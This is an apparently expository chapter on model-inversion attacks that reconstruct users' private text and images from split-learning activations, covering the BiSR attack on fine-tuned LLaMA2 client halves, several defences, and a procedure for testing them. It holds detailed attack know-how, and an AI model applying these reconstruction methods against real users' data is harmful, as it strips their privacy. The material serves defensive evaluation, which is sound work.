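Suppose a hospital takes the first blocks of a public language model, trains them further on its own records, and keeps the new weights secret. The server can't run ActInv through the exact client half, but it has the published version. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested this case with BiSR.

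The attack has two stages that need only activations. In the first, the attacker runs auxiliary text through the public blocks, trains a small decoder to turn the resulting activations back into tokens, and applies the decoder to the client's activations. In the second, the attacker improves the recovered text with a search much like ActInv's, also run through the public blocks. During training, the attacker can also use the gradients that the client returns from its final layers.

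In the main test, the client trained its part of LLaMA2-7B privately on programming tasks for up to 24,000 steps before joining the server to train on questions about everyday physical tasks. The client used LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices added to the published weights. In a second test, the client used Vicuna, a chat model that others had made by training LLaMA2 further, and the attacker used LLaMA2's weights. The scores are ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100.

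| Client's private training | Decoder only | Decoder and search | Decoder, search and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 82.9 | 93.2 |
| 4,800 steps | 78.0 | 79.3 | 91.7 |
| 14,400 steps | 81.1 | 79.4 | 92.1 |
| 24,000 steps | 82.6 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| Vicuna instead of LLaMA2 | 82.3 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

Private training did not noticeably weaken the attack. The small differences between step counts are mostly within the reported variation of about two to four points. A hospital that relies on this kind of training to hide its client half therefore gets almost no protection. For a finished model, only the first two columns of scores are relevant, since the server receives no gradients.

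The decoder's score did depend on its training text. When Chen and colleagues trained it on news articles whose names and dates they had swapped for similar ones, it scored 95.6 on the original articles, compared with 74.2 when they replaced the names and dates with generic tags. A tester who strips personal details from the auxiliary text could therefore miss leaks of such details, which matter most.

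The experiment doesn't cover every kind of private training. LoRA starts from the published weights and usually changes the model's behaviour without rebuilding it, and nobody trained these client blocks to resist inversion. A client half that was trained from scratch would be a much harder target. The nearest evidence comes from a baseline decoder that Chen and colleagues trained on blocks with the right structure but without the published weights. On LLaMA2 it scored between 33 and 60 across five datasets, while the decoder trained on the published blocks scored between 65 and 96. Even the lower scores are surprisingly high for an attacker who doesn't know which vector stands for which word, so the baseline may have kept some public component, such as the embedding table.

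The result may not extend to images either. Chen and colleagues compared language models with image models and suggest that only language models may stay this close to their published versions. A developer who has trained a public image encoder further has to run the equivalent test on it.

The embedding attacks suggest two ways to attack a client half that has moved far from any public model. If a few of its inputs leak, an attacker could try to learn a conversion from its activations to those of the public version, as *ALGEN* does for embeddings. If none leak, the attacker could try unpaired translation. A split model would supply plenty of vectors, since 450 messages of 112 tokens give about 50,000. But vectors from the same message are related, and Jha and colleagues tested their method on embeddings of whole texts from encoders trained for similar purposes. It might work better on hidden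 states, which stay close to individual words, or it might fail as it often did on medical records.

To measure the effect of private training in a particular system, a developer can train two decoders on the same text, one with activations from the published blocks and the other with activations from the real client half. The difference between their scores on the same users' activations shows how much protection the secret weights add. If the scores are close, as the LLaMA2 results suggest they often will be, the developer should treat the server as having white-box access.

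## Judging a defence under each kind of access

A defence against inversion can remove information from the activations, so that many inputs fit what the server receives, or it can hide the mapping from inputs to activations, so that the server can't interpret what it receives. Random noise and dropped activations remove information, while blocked queries and secret client layers hide the mapping. Both kinds of defence can defeat a server that only observes activations. A server that can also query the client can learn a hidden mapping, but it still can't recover information that the client never sent.

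### Two sources of error

Suppose the server doesn't know the client half f1 but can assign a probability to each possibility. Its lowest expected squared error when guessing one number x of the input is the variance of x given the activations z. A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits that error in two:

Var(x | z) = E[Var(x | z, f1) | z] + Var(E[x | z, f1] | z)

The first term is the error that would remain if the server knew the client half exactly. The second is the extra error from not knowing it. Enough queries, or a copy of the weights, bring the second term to zero but leave the first unchanged.

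In the earlier example with two numbers, the error for a was 1/12 in both cases. It came entirely from the second term when the client sent a or 1 − a, and entirely from the first term when the client sent only b.

The same operation can remove information or hide the mapping, depending on whether it changes from one message to the next. If an app adds one secret noise pattern to every user's activations, an attacker who can query the client learns to subtract it. If the app draws new noise for each message, the attacker learns only what the noise looks like on average.

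The server can reduce fresh noise by averaging if the client sends nearly the same activations repeatedly, as a security camera does when it films an empty corridor. If each message carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, averaging k messages reduces the standard deviation to σ/√k, which is a tenth of σ after 100 frames. A test of a random defence therefore has to include repeated inputs if the product sends them.

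### An undefended model that passes

The 2019 experiments by He and colleagues show why a query-free test can't be the only test of a defence. Their CIFAR-10 classifier, cut after its fourth convolutional layer and ReLU, had no defence. The table gives the SSIM of the reconstructions for each kind of access.

| Server's access | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Client's weights | 0.69 |
| Queries, with images like the client's | 0.68 |
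| No queries, same training data and architecture | 0.18 |
| No queries, different data, same architecture | 0.17 |
| No queries, same data, different architecture | 0.27 |
| No queries, different data and architecture | 0.05 |

The undefended model passes all four query-free tests under the 0.3 threshold, so it would also pass with a defence that did nothing. If a developer adds noise to this model and then measures 0.15 without queries, the developer can't tell from that result whether the noise had any effect.

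The tests with weights or queries start near 0.7, so there is room for a defence to change the score. The next table adds invented scores for two defences, one that removes information and one that hides the mapping.

| Server's access | Undefended | Removes information (invented) | Hides the mapping (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's weights | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Queries | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
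| No queries | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A developer who ran only the query-free test would choose the defence that hides the mapping. That defence would stop protecting anyone once the server's operator installed the app and could query the client.

### Noise and dropout

In their journal version, He and colleagues tested two random defences against a white-box search, including at the cut in the example above. In one, the client adds normal or Laplace noise to either the input or the activations. Noise on the activations reduced accuracy less for the same degree of protection. But on MNIST, the standard deviation of the normal noise had to stay below 0.8 to keep the classifier's accuracy above 95%, and at that level the attack still reached an SSIM above 0.4 and a PSNR above 8.5 dB. He and colleagues conclude that noise isn't a practical defence. The PSNR figure is weak evidence for this, since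 an all-black picture scores higher, so their conclusion depends on the SSIM and the printed pictures.

The other defence was dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero:

z = f1(x) ⊙ M

Here ⊙ is elementwise multiplication, and each entry of M is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise. Classifiers tolerate this fairly well because many activations carry overlapping information. On the CIFAR-10 model in the example, dropout lowered the white-box SSIM from 0.69 to below 0.25 and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8%. He and colleagues write that this fully protects the data, and that the attacker gets nothing useful once r reaches 0.6. On MNIST, splits deeper in the network needed less dropout, from r = 0.9 after the first ReLU to 0.2 after the second pooling layer.

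The drop from 0.69 is a real effect on that particular attack. But He and colleagues describe no change to the attack to allow for dropout. The original search looks for an image that reproduces every number in z, including the zeros that dropout inserted. An attacker who knows about the defence can leave the zeros out of the comparison:

min over x of Σ (f1(x)ᵢ − zᵢ)², summed over every i with zᵢ ≠ 0

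Assuming ordinary two-by-two pooling earlier in the network, the fourth layer outputs 128 maps of 16 by 16, or 32,768 values. Dropout at r = 0.6 leaves this attacker with roughly 13,100 of them. If the ReLU had already set half of those to zero, about 6,500 usable values would remain, which is still more than the image's 3,072 pixel values. That doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction, but it makes complete protection seem unlikely.

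Repetition weakens dropout further. If the server receives the same image five times, it misses a given activation only when the client drops it all five times, which happens with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

*Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025) reports a stronger test. The attacker has the client's weights and the full training set, and trains a decoder for each defended model, so the decoder can learn to compensate for missing or noisy values. The client runs the first two convolutional layers of a VGG11 classifier. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and FaceScrub, a set of face photographs. It shows the typical error per pixel, converted from the paper's squared errors on the assumption that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

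| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 pixel error, out of 255 | FaceScrub accuracy | FaceScrub pixel error, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.86% | 10 | 86.69% | 8 |
| Narrow layer at the cut | 90.87% | 16 | 85.12% | 13 |
| Narrow layer and distance-correlation penalty | 89.52% | 23 | 83.42% | 16 |
| Narrow layer and dropout | 87.75% | 26 | 79.30% | 18 |
| Narrow layer, noise and adversarial training | 87.78% | 47 | 80.14% | 32 |
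| The same, with conditional-entropy training | 87.62% | 48 | 80.33% | 37 |

Adding dropout to the narrow layer lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three more points, and the typical reconstructed pixel was still off by only 26 levels. The white-box search on the undefended model in the example had almost the same error, 27 levels, and people could easily recognise those pictures. The two networks differ, so this doesn't directly refute the 2021 result, but it suggests that much of dropout's apparent protection came from testing it with an attack that ignored dropout.

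Adversarial training did much better. During training, the developer runs a simulated attacker alongside the model and rewards the client half when the attacker's reconstructions are poor. Combined with noise, this raised the attacker's error on CIFAR-10 to 47 levels, compared with 64 for a picture of a single shade. On faces, the same defence raised the error to only 32 levels and lowered accuracy by more than six points compared with the undefended model.

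### Penalties on what the activations keep

A distance-correlation penalty discourages the client half from preserving the layout of the data. For a batch of images, the client computes the distance between every pair of images and the distance between every pair of activations. It centres both tables so that every row and column averages zero, which gives A and B, and then computes

dCor² = Σ AⱼₖBⱼₖ / √(Σ Aⱼₖ² · Σ Bⱼₖ²)

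Distance correlation (dCor) is high when images that are far apart also have activations that are far apart. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus a multiple of the logarithm of dCor. If the true dCor were zero, the activations would be independent of the images and therefore useless for classification. In practice dCor stays well above zero, and a moderately low value doesn't guarantee that a decoder will fail.

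Erdoğan and colleagues tested this penalty on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with three layers on the client. The penalty raised UnSplit's error from 0.065 to about 0.08 on MNIST and from 0.177 to 0.181 on Fashion-MNIST. The stolen copy of the client half classified about as well as the original. They also compared the pictures from three attacks. The penalty badly degraded only those from the 2019 query-free attack, and affected those from the white-box search and UnSplit much less. They conclude that an attacker with more capabilities can largely offset the defence.

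UnSplit makes no queries either, so query access doesn't explain the difference. UnSplit may have done better because it uses the activations to improve its imitation. If the 2019 attack again had no dataset, as in the paper's main comparison, it was also badly handicapped even without the penalty. A developer who used that attack alone would have greatly overestimated the penalty's protection. The decoder test in the table measures the protection more clearly. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the typical error from 16 to 23 levels.

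Conditional-entropy training has a firmer basis. The conditional entropy H(x | z) measures how uncertain the input remains once someone has seen the activations. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* proves that the mean squared error of any attack is at least

(1 / 2πe) · exp(2H(x | z) / d)

where d is the number of values in the image. Suppose the remaining uncertainty about each pixel is normal and independent, with standard deviation s. Then H(x | z) = (d/2) log(2πe s²), and the bound gives exactly s². It applies even to an attacker with the weights and unlimited queries, because it depends only on what the activations leave undetermined.

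The researchers raise this entropy during training by adding noise to the activations and treating them as a set of clusters, roughly three for each class. The added loss is

Σⱼ πⱼ (−log πⱼ + ½ log(|Σⱼ + Σₚ| / |Σₚ|))

where πⱼ is the share of images in cluster j, Σⱼ is the covariance matrix that describes the cluster's spread, Σₚ is the covariance of the noise, and the bars denote determinants. The logarithm is small when images in a cluster have activations that differ by less than the noise. The noise then blurs the differences between, for example, two photographs of cats, while cats and lorries stay far enough apart for the server to classify them.

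The method can rank versions of a model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum error for a particular product. That would require the entropy of the images themselves, which nobody can compute for photographs, so the researchers substituted a convenient constant. The bound also concerns the average error per pixel, and a face can remain identifiable when that error is fairly large. In the tests, the gains over the best existing defence were modest, from 47 to 48 levels on CIFAR-10 and from 32 to 37 on faces, with almost no loss of accuracy.

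### Sending fewer numbers

The defence in *LightSplit* has the client multiply its activations by a fixed random matrix and send only the result:

z̃ = Rᵀz

In one test, the projection reduced 4,096 numbers to 512. The server knows R, so any protection comes from the part of z that the projection discards. A second component, within-class compaction, adds a training penalty on the distance between each image's projected activations and the average for its class.

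Although 512 numbers can't in general determine the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, photographs have so much structure that far fewer than 3,072 numbers may be enough. *LightSplit* cites a proof that someone with a suitable generative model can recover a signal from a few random measurements. An attack with an image generator would therefore be a natural test, but the paper's three main attacks (SDAR, FORA and UnSplit) don't use one.

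All three work without queries. The table shows SDAR's mean squared error on CIFAR-10 with four blocks on the client, for a server without labels and one with them. The compaction weight sets the strength of the training penalty.

| What the client sends | Server without labels | Server with labels |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.0076 | 0.0090 |
| 8 times fewer numbers | 0.0163 | 0.0170 |
| 8 times fewer, compaction weight 0.01 | 0.0263 | 0.0195 |
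| 8 times fewer, compaction weight 0.1 | 0.0191 | 0.1013 |
| 32 times fewer, compaction weight 0.1 | 0.1486 | 0.0419 |

The projection alone roughly doubled the error in both columns, which is fairly consistent evidence that it helps. The lower rows are much less reliable. At the fourth setting, the server with labels had five times the error of the server without them, although it could have ignored the labels and run the other version of the attack. Errors of 0.10 and 0.15 are well above the 0.063 an attacker would get by guessing a blank picture without looking at the activations. They show that SDAR's training went wrong, so we can't use them to judge how much a working attack would recover.

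UnSplit's results have the same problem in a more extreme form. Against *LightSplit*, its reconstructions were entirely black on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. At the shallower cut, UnSplit's error on each dataset was almost identical at every compression ratio and compaction weight. The paper treats this as resistance to reconstruction, but an attack that got stuck would produce the same pattern, because a black image has the same error however much the client compresses its activations.

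The most useful evidence comes from a decoder that the researchers trained on real pairs of images and activations. They use it as an upper bound on leakage, and explain that it measures what the defence removed, whereas an attack through a shadow model measures only what that attack recovered. *LightSplit* increased the decoder's perceptual error, measured by LPIPS, by a factor of up to 7.2, but increased the error of FORA's query-free attack by at most about 40%. The test with pairs supports the defence more strongly here because, without the defence, the decoder's reconstructions were much clearer than FORA's.

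The protection also lowers accuracy. In separate tests, sending one-eighth as many numbers reduced accuracy from 87.24% to about 83.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.47% to 52.83% on CIFAR-100. When the server learned how to expand the compressed activations, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only to 56.49%.

### Ensembler and the secret choice of networks

Blocking queries is the simplest way to hide the mapping, and it leaves the activations unchanged. It only helps if the operator has no other access to the client half. Keeping the client's layers secret is a slightly stronger defence, but the experiments on LLaMA2 showed that it achieves little when those layers stay close to a public model.

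In *Ensembler*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) propose a more elaborate secret. The client computes the first layer, adds a predefined noise pattern and sends the result to the server. In place of the usual server half, the server runs ten networks on this input and returns all ten outputs. The client combines only three to five of them, keeping its selection secret, and runs the final layer itself.

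Training has three stages:

1. The developer trains ten complete networks, each with a different noise pattern, so that their weights differ.
2. The client secretly chooses its subset.
3. The chosen server networks stay fixed while the client retrains its own first and last layers to work with them. A penalty discourages the new first layer from producing activations similar to those of the original networks.

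This defence targets the 2019 query-free attack. If the server trains its shadow model through the wrong subset of networks, the model may classify well but produce activations unlike the client's. Ten networks have about 1,000 subsets, or 210 if the server knows that the client uses four. Liu and colleagues argue that the server can't tell which of its shadow models is correct, because each one looks plausible.

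The number of subsets is too small to give much protection by itself. If each shadow model took an hour to train, a server could train one for each of 210 subsets in under nine days on a single graphics processor. It could then compare the shadow models' activations with those it has received and keep the closest match, much as FORA does. FORA doesn't use the server half, so it could avoid the secret selection, though it would still have to imitate the client's first layer.

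An attacker with queries has an even easier task. The selection happens after the activations leave the client, so it doesn't affect the pairs of images and activations. An inverse network learns to subtract a noise pattern that is the same in every message. The only remaining protection would be the small amount of information lost in the first layer.

Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that the server can't query the client, though their attacker knows the architecture and the training data. They tested only shadow-model attacks. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack scored an SSIM of 0.49 without a defence and 0.29 with Ensembler. An attack through all ten networks scored only 0.06, and the researchers rightly report both results because the choice of attack made such a large difference. Shredder, an earlier defence that trains its noise, also reached 0.29, with a slightly larger loss of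 accuracy.

However, the attack on the undefended model was weak, with a PSNR of 9.86 dB, about 2 dB below that of a blank grey rectangle. The inverse network of He and colleagues reached about 49 dB after one convolutional layer of a different CIFAR-10 classifier. On a set of celebrity faces, a single network with fixed noise scored 0.27 without Ensembler, already below the 0.3 threshold. The experiments show that the secret selection hinders one kind of query-free attack, but they provide little evidence of what a better-equipped server could recover.

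### What each test covered

| Defence | How it protects | Attackers in the tests above |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and dropout, 2021 | Removes information | Search with the client's weights |
| Distance-correlation penalty, 2022 test | Removes information | Search with the weights, and two attacks without queries |
| Ensembler, 2024 | Mainly hides the mapping | Shadow models without queries |
| Conditional-entropy training, 2025 | Removes information | Trained decoder and image generator, both with the weights |
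| LightSplit, 2026 | Removes information | SDAR, FORA and UnSplit without queries, and a decoder trained on real pairs |

Of the defences in the table, Ensembler depends most on the server having neither query access to the client nor the client's weights. It is also the only one that nobody tested against an attacker with either, so a developer would have to run that test before relying on it.

### A procedure for testing a defence

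1. Run every attack on an undefended version of the model. If an attack fails there, its failure on the defended model is no evidence for the defence. The undefended version should have the same cut and the same architecture, including any extra layers. In the VGG11 tests, the narrow layer alone raised the CIFAR-10 error from 10 to 16 levels, and a comparison with the original network would have credited that gain to whatever defence came with it.

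2. Test each level of access that the server's operator could plausibly reach. Start with a decoder trained on many real pairs and a search with the client's weights, since these show how much information remains. Then run the query-free attacks on both versions of the model. If the defended model leaks much more with pairs than without them, most of its protection depends on keeping the operator away from the client half.

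3. Let the attacker know the defence. Cryptographers make the same assumption about ciphers. The attacker should know the method and its settings, and train its decoder on defended activations. Only values that the client really keeps secret, such as the noise it draws for each message, should stay hidden. Leggio and colleagues' shuffled tokens looked private until a second network put them back in order. *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems* (2022) reports a more general attack, which restores private details from activations that a defence has already obscured. The image-generator attack GLASS also revealed private information when its designers tested it against seven defences.

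4. State what the attacker had to work with: the number of pairs, the number and source of auxiliary images, the computing time, and how often the client sent the same input. A claim that a defence withstood 100 queries is useful if the reader can see the number. For random defences, the tester should also try averaging over repeated messages.

5. Report the worst cases. For each level of access, this means the most successful attack, and the most successful of several training runs. The best attack can change with the data: in the tests of conditional-entropy training, a plain decoder did better on CIFAR-10, and an attack with an image generator did better on Tiny ImageNet. The worst individual images matter too. If 90 reconstructions have an SSIM of 0.2 and ten have 0.7, the average is 0.25, and ten people have lost their privacy in a system that appears to pass.

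The report should give the model's accuracy at the same settings as the privacy scores, so that a developer can't quote the privacy of a strong setting with the accuracy of a weak one. It should also show some of the reconstructed pictures. When He and colleagues applied dropout after the first ReLU on MNIST, the scores suggested better protection than at some deeper cuts. They suspect that the digits were still recognisable and that changes in brightness had lowered the scores.

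### When a weaker test is enough

A defence can fail white-box testing and still be adequate in practice. The shop chain that runs its own model on its own cameras may have good reason to think that its cloud provider will never get the client half. If a defence stops every attack the provider could carry out without the client's weights, its failure against a provider that has them may not matter. Requiring it to pass the white-box test as well could lower accuracy by several points, as on FaceScrub, and in a medical system the extra errors could harm patients.

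The objection is stronger for small devices. Liu and colleagues designed Ensembler for clients that can run only a single layer at the start of the network, where it is very hard to remove enough information without ruining the classification. Encryption avoids the choice between accuracy and privacy but is slow. Liu and colleagues report that a batch of 128 images took 4.13 seconds with Ensembler, 3.94 seconds with the ordinary split model and 309.7 seconds with an encryption-based system. The server half can also run inside secure hardware that the operator can't read, but He and colleagues note that this needs special processors and careful handling of the encryption keys. If neither encryption nor secure hardware is practical and the developer rejects every imperfect defence, the likely alternative is to send the raw images to the cloud, which is worse for users.

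These are good reasons to deploy a defence that fails a white-box test, but the developer still needs the test result to know what users would lose if the assumption about access turned out to be wrong. The privacy claim should include that assumption, as in "The cloud provider can't reconstruct recognisable images as long as it can't run the camera's half of the model." The developer also needs evidence for the assumption, and has to check it again whenever the client half appears in a new product or passes through another company's server.

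If the server stores activations, a later leak of the client half also exposes old messages, so misjudging an attacker's access does more harm. A defence that hides the mapping is therefore much safer when the server deletes activations as soon as it has returned an answer. The client can't check that an untrusted server does this, which is a strong reason to prefer a defence that removes information from the activations wherever the loss of accuracy is tolerable.
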